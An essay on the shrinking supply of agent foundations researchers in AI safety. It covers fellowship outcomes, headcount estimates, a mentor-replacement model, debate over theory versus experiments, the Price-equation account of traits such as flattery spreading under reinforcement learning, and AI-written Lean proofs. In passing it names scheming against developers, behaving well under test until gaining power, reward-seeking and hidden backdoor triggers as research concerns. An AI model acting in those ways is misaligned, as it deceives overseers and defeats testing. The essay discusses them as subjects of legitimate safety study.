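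Another former fellow, unnamed in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, described their current work as "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team. That team left the institute in June 2024. By contrast, the fellow who stayed with Kosoy's agenda had a paid position on it. These cases fit the idea that people stayed in theory when someone would employ them to do it, though Kosoy may also have hired the most committed fellow.

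Kwa and Hebbar stayed in technical research but moved from questions about agents toward models that already existed. Besides proving when a penalty in training protects against errors in the reward, Kwa helped write a paper that proves minimum levels of accuracy for a small network trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The researchers tried 102 ways of constructing such a proof and found that shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of how the network worked. According to MATS, Hebbar coauthored experiments on training that makes language models more resistant to harmful behavior and removes their hidden triggers. Neither paper shows whether they moved for money, because the models were becoming more important, or because they believed the older questions were not yielding answers.

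People with mathematical training in other streams made similar moves. According to MATS, Johannes Treutlein was a fellow in Hubinger's stream in summer 2022, helped write the paper on rewarding honest forecasters, started a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and has worked on stress-testing alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Treutlein had already published theory, so difficulty producing results probably wasn't the reason for the change. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another of Hubinger's former fellows, instead found a mathematical subject that employers and funders would support, though it was about neural networks.

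## What happens to the field's theoretical capacity if fewer newcomers learn agent foundations?

Publicly available figures suggest that about 7 to 30 people worked full time on agent foundations in 2025. In a field that small, gaining one fewer mentor each year could substantially reduce the number of mentors within a decade. The importance of that loss would depend on whether the field's problems are important and whether anyone else could solve them, including mathematicians from other fields and, since 2026, AI systems.

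### What theory needs besides theorists

Theoretical capacity consists of people who can do the work, people who can teach it, paid positions, and open problems clear enough to give to a newcomer. A field can lose one of these and keep the others. When MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in 2024, paid positions disappeared, but Demski kept proving theorems about trust and took on mentees in 2025.

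UK AISI has written up research questions for academics outside AI safety. One is which large-scale quantities would predict what a network becomes, given that developers control only a few settings of its training run, such as the learning rate and the choice of data. A physicist could start on this without knowing anything about alignment. In agent foundations, by contrast, finding the right formal version of a question is part of the job, as MATS warns applicants to its Theory track. A beginner therefore depends on a mentor for the problem as well as for help with the proof.

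Agent foundations also needs specialists to check its results. Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal on the science of understanding and steering AI systems, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Kosoy and Murfet are on its senior editorial board. Outsiders could use the summaries to learn which results specialists trust, but the journal will have few specialists to review papers on agent foundations.

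### How many people work on agent foundations?

The most detailed recent headcount is in Shallow Review, the annual catalog of technical safety research. It estimates how many full-time researchers work on many of the research agendas and lists some of the past year's papers and posts for each. The table gives its figures for the year to November 2025.

| Research agenda | Full-time researchers | Papers and posts listed |
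|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | — | 10 |
| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 4 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Formal models of how future AI will behave | 1–10 | 10 |
| Other work on corrigibility (accepting correction) | 1–10 | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces | 1–10 | 7 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 5–10 | 4 |
| Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 17 |
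| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |

Four of these agendas clearly fit the strict rule: agent foundations, tiling agents (Demski's work on successors), natural abstractions (Wentworth's work on a theory of concepts) and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Three of the four have headcount estimates, which add up to 5 to 23 people.

The 2025 Shallow Review gives no estimate for agent foundations but names at least eight people. Five of them were in Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, in 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* put the group at 1 to 10 full-time researchers, which Altair corrected to about two in a comment on the review. If the eight people named in 2025 amount to between two and eight full-time researchers, the strict total is 7 to 31. Adding the other five theoretical agendas in the table raises it to between 16 and 81.

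The true strict figure is probably in the lower half of its range, because Altair corrected the original estimate toward its bottom end and some people appear twice. For example, Shallow Review lists Demski under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 620 full-time technical researchers in the field. On that basis, between 1 and 5 percent of them worked on agent foundations, which is similar to the topic's recent share of places in the general training programs. So the programs were not obviously training fewer theorists than the existing mix of researchers would suggest. But the two sources count people differently, and neither is precise. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* spent only about two hours on each entry, and one company complained that the titles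 of its three listed outputs were made up. According to Shallow Review's *Methodology*, the catalog uses only public information and mostly captures work that is far enough along for a paper, which early theoretical work often isn't.

### How fewer fellows lead to fewer mentors

A simple model connects training places with the future supply of teachers. Each year, the number of mentors grows or shrinks by the factor

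g = 1 − a + k·r·s

Here a is the share of mentors who leave each year, and k is the number of new fellows per mentor. A share r of those fellows stay in theory, and a share s of those who stay become mentors. The values below are illustrative because nobody has measured any of the four.

Suppose there are ten mentors and a fifth of them leave each year (a = 0.2). Each mentor takes two fellows each year (k = 2), half of the fellows stay in theory (r = 0.5), and a fifth of those become mentors (s = 0.2). Two mentors leave each year and two new ones replace them, so the number stays at ten. If each mentor takes only one fellow, the number of mentors falls by 10 percent a year.

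| Scenario | Yearly factor | Mentors after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Two fellows per mentor | 1.0 | 10 |
| One fellow per mentor | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Two fellows per mentor, but only a quarter stay in theory | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| One fellow per mentor, but only a tenth of mentors leave each year | 1.0 | 10 |
| One fellow per mentor, plus one new mentor a year from another field | 0.9, plus 1 a year | 10 |

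Halving the number of training places reduces the field's theoretical capacity as much as halving the share of fellows who stay. Adding places would therefore achieve little if fellows could not find jobs in theoretical research afterwards. Keeping the existing mentors can help as much as doubling the number of fellows.

The model omits the years a fellow needs to become a mentor. Suppose this takes five years longer than the model assumes. If the number of fellows halved today, the number of mentors would stay at ten for five years, because earlier fellows would keep becoming mentors, and then fall to between six and seven by the tenth year. The current number of theorists is therefore poor evidence about the effect of recent changes in training, and restoring the training places would take just as long to help.

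It also omits people who arrive from mathematics, physics or economics. One such person a year who could mentor would be enough to prevent the decline, as the last row of the table shows. If mentors leave independently of one another and new ones arrive at random, chance would typically leave even the balanced version with about four mentors more or fewer than ten after five years.

The few real numbers available are not enough to tell which scenario is closest. The general programs had between 6 and 18 theory places in the year to spring 2026. Spread over ten mentors, that would be 0.6 to 1.8 fellows each, below the two needed for balance. But this count leaves out the specialist programs, and some of the places were part-time. Demski's mentees from 2025 have so far done better than the one-in-ten rate the model assumes, but there were only four.

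### The argument for concern

A decline in agent foundations is worrying if experiments on current models cannot settle some alignment problems, the theory that could settle them takes years to learn, and the people who teach it are hard to replace.

MATS describes its Theory track as a bet that some of the hardest questions, about agency, optimization, trust and how thinking is structured, "will not be settled by scaling current empirical techniques." Some researchers who mainly do experiments also doubt that good results on present models will carry over to future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their developers, made such tests its second priority because they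 cannot show what the next generation of models will do. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the new first priority as a "Science of Scheming", which studies how trends such as longer training tasks shape behavior.

This is good evidence that testing present models is not enough. It is weaker evidence for agent foundations, because Apollo wanted a theory of how training shapes models rather than of agents in general.

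Wentworth argues for the second claim. He thinks any progress on the core problems requires roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a PhD, though he himself has only an undergraduate degree. After trying to train people without this background, he concluded that nothing can replace years of technical study.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, also explains why short programs might lose the people who choose hard problems. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who join a program such as MATS. Alice spends several months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is so hard, realizes she has made no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on safety by debate and produces some small results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Funders can see that Bob is making progress, but they can't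 easily see whether it will help humanity survive. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob, even if every decision was reasonable.

Thomas Larsen took a path somewhat like Alice's, moving from Wentworth's stream at MATS to MIRI and then to policy. But Alice's story is equally consistent with her problem being a bad one to work on. Wentworth says he is not trying to persuade skeptics that most of the field works on easy problems, and he refers readers to other essays for that argument.

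Some agendas depend on very few people. Shallow Review names only Demski under tiling agents, and Kosoy's agenda has three full-time researchers. If the people working on an agenda stopped, their papers would remain, but a newcomer would have nobody to ask which approaches had failed and why, since researchers rarely publish failed attempts.

Wentworth's own solution weakens this last claim. He wants the field to recruit physicists and give them a community largely separate from the current one. If years of technical study matter most, physics departments already provide them, and the field needs teachers mainly to explain its problems. A good list of open problems and a yearly conference could do part of that. Losing a mentor would still hurt, but less than if each theorist had to learn everything from another theorist.

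### The argument against

One objection is that MIRI already tried agent foundations for more than a decade, after which its leaders lost hope that it would produce significant results in time. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported writes in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment* that MIRI made important progress in agent foundations but was too isolated and paid too little attention to earlier research in other fields. If that is right, the disappointing results were partly due to how MIRI worked rather than to the subject, and newcomers trained in mathematics departments might do better.

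Shallow Review listed six outputs from three people for Kosoy's agenda, and 33 from at least 100 people for reverse engineering. These counts don't show that theorists are several times as productive, because an output may be a forum post and Shallow Review was probably more selective in crowded subjects. But they do make it hard to argue that theorists produce nothing. A stronger criticism is that few people outside the subject have used the theorists' work, and nobody has yet used a tiling theorem to build a safer AI system.

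*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* raises a broader objection. It argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that alignment will go the same way. It was criticizing ARC's attempt to explain neural networks mathematically, but the objection applies even more strongly to work that does not start from networks. There is a precedent in language research, where critics long held that neural networks learned only the surface of language and missed something essential, but the networks kept improving.

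The comparison has a weakness. Developers trying to make a model more capable can usually test whether they succeeded and try again if they failed. But a system that knew it was being tested could behave well until it had the power to do otherwise, and developers might not get another attempt. ARC's later theorem about wide random networks is also a modest counterexample to the claim that elaborate mathematics doesn't lead to progress in deep learning.

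Idealized agents may also be poor descriptions of trained networks. Demski's theorems are about agents that maximize expected utility, but in Christina Lu's experiments, a language model's character shifted with the user's latest message, which is hard to describe as steady pursuit of one goal. Theorists can reply that systems trained to complete long and difficult tasks may become more like the ideal as they improve, because inconsistent goals waste effort. Nobody has shown how close they will get, and this is probably the most important disagreement in the dispute. If capable systems stay as changeable as today's chatbots, results about rational agents will be little help in understanding them.

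Two later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about it. One thought that much of what Wentworth criticizes is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. This reviewer also said that the field, including many approaches in agent foundations, was growing every year. The other found much of the essay insightful but thought good researchers could also make progress by following their curiosity, without always aiming at the central problem.

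### A theory of how traits spread

Those who favor experiments also argue that experiments lead to better theory. A recent example allows a partial test of this claim. On December 3, 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), qualitative arguments had dominated this subject, and the researchers wanted measurements that could test them. They checked the framework on several training setups. Four of the seven authors work at Apollo, and the others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

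Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, developed a related theory at Cambridge and arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a model whose possible answers stay the same while their probabilities change, the equation takes a simple form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and z̄ is the share of answers that have it. The number w is the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. Under the equation, a trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that have it more likely.

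Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user. A training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.2 − 0.95) = 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24 percent. Flattery would spread even if the developers rewarded only correct answers, provided that flattering answers happened to be correct more often. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. They tested the equation on language models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and its estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

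The equation alone can't be used to predict anything about future models, because it is true of any change in probabilities, just as a bank balance always changes by deposits minus withdrawals. To make a forecast, a researcher needs to know in advance which traits will go with high reward. Apollo Research's framework leads to the forecast that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more variety it needs, and the boundary is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

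This supports the case for experiments fairly well. Researchers who work closely with trained models produced a general theory, tested it and used it to draw conclusions about systems that nobody has trained yet. Other experimental groups are trying similar things. For example, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how the traits a model has before reinforcement learning affect which ones grow during it, since traits that are already common can have an advantage.

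But these ideas also came from conceptual work. Jan Betley, whose experiments first showed emergent misalignment, now thinks poor concepts are holding back alignment science. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026), Betley proposes describing models by the internal computations that training strengthens or weakens. Betley takes this idea from an essay on how training selects an AI system's motivations. That essay draws on Alex Turner's conceptual argument that a trained system does not necessarily pursue reward. Some conceptual work therefore came before the measurements, although it was about trained systems and would not meet the strict rule.

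The framework also tracks only changes during training in traits that someone has thought to measure. It cannot answer the older questions of whether a system would build a successor that shares its goals, or what it would do in a situation unlike any it met in training. Soubki and colleagues, who work in a department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics, are roughly the kind of people Wentworth wants to recruit, but they chose to study trained models.

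### What changes when AI can write the proofs?

AI systems can now settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample is a function that meets the conjecture's condition but sends several inputs to the same output, so it has no inverse. AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A shortage of people who can prove difficult theorems should therefore limit agent foundations much less than it did in 2022.

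David Lorell, who works with Wentworth on natural abstractions, has already used AI this way. The theorem concerns natural latents, which are summaries of what different observations have in common. For example, either of two gas samples from the same tank is enough to work out the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the details of one sample give no further information about the other. If different minds tend to form concepts of this kind, people may be able to translate an AI system's concepts into their own.

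For two observations X and Y and a summary V, researchers measure how far V is from this ideal by adding three terms:

I(X;Y|V) + I(V;X|Y) + I(V;Y|X)

Each term measures how much two of the variables reveal about each other to someone who already knows the third. The first is zero if V captures everything that X and Y share. The other two are zero if X and Y each contain everything that the pair reveals about V. V can be partly random. By the theorem, if a random summary comes close to the ideal, so does some summary that a fixed rule computes from X and Y. Its error, measured in a corresponding way, is at most C times as large, where C is the same number in every case.

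Lorell and Wentworth once thought they had a proof with C = 9, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in it. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, reports spending about a month trying different ways to have AI models construct a proof in Lean. This produced a valid proof with C = 1,771. Readers then used their own AI models to lower C to 698, 517, 96 and finally below 7. Another computation showed that C must be greater than 2.

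This success depended on having a clear problem to hand over. Once Lorell published an exact statement that a computer could check, other people could improve the result without a fellowship or a weekly meeting. Lorell and Wentworth had already spent years deciding what a natural latent is and why this theorem about it would be useful, which is work that is harder to hand over.

The discussion also shows how easily a correct proof can establish the wrong statement. One reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, and was satisfied with the formal definitions after looking them over. The reader later noticed that the theorem covered only a weaker kind of natural latent than intended, and had to prove the intended version too. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is what the researcher meant. For the original theorem,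 another reader had independently formalized the conjecture, without AI and before Lorell's post. Lorell's proof also established this version, which is much better evidence that the formal statement was the intended one than a check by a second AI model would be.

Besides filling in proofs, AI can help a researcher choose a better question. One contributor disliked that the theorem adds different kinds of error together and wanted a stronger result that kept them apart. Claude Opus 5 showed that this stronger version is false. In its counterexample, X is a fair coin toss and Y is an unreliable copy of it. The summary V reveals X with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. Every rule without randomness then either captures too little of what X and Y share or has an error at least 1/λ times as large as V's on the remaining terms, a ratio that grows without limit as λ shrinks. Claude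 also explained why randomness helps and suggested a different generalization that might be true. The contributor agreed that the original idea was wrong and started on a weaker one.

AI was less help in deciding whether the question mattered. The same contributor had used many tokens on the problem but did not think it was particularly important for research on natural abstractions. Lorell chose not to write the proof out in ordinary language and had not studied its details closely. Another reader asked why there was no simple proof. Perhaps a missing theory would make it short, or perhaps the conjecture was unnatural to begin with. Theorists would learn more from finding out than from lowering C from 96 to 7. AI could also recreate the problem Wentworth complained about within theory, by drawing people toward questions whose answers a computer can check and away from those that still need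 a definition.

So the scarce skill now seems to be choosing definitions and judging which theorems matter, at least when AI can do the proof. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) agrees with the creators of First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, that most research in mathematics consists of figuring out what the question is. However, the evidence from agent foundations is mainly one theorem and the discussion around it, and AI models may get better at judgment too.

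Demski's advice to applicants, as reported by MATS, is that someone with deep philosophical ability but almost no mathematics would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, while a strong mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. AI now helps a great deal with proofs but much less with judging what is useful, so more philosophers may be able to contribute, provided they learn enough mathematics to read a formal statement and notice when it is wrong.

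Using AI models for proofs could help or hurt training. Mathematicians often learn which definitions work by trying to prove things with them and failing. A fellow who gives every proof to an AI model might produce more theorems but learn less from each. Collas (2026) raises a similar concern about mathematics as a whole, asking what the work will become for the next generation and whether institutions will still fund the slow process that leads to shared understanding. In the mentor model, this loss of learning would lower s, the share of theorists who become able to teach, even while the number of papers rose.

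On the other hand, AI could make a short fellowship much better suited to theory. Demski's fellows aim to choose a topic by the second week of a ten-week program. Until recently, one difficult proof could have taken the rest of the program. If AI can find a proof or a counterexample in a few days, a fellow could try several definitions in one summer, see which fail, and discuss the reasons with a mentor.
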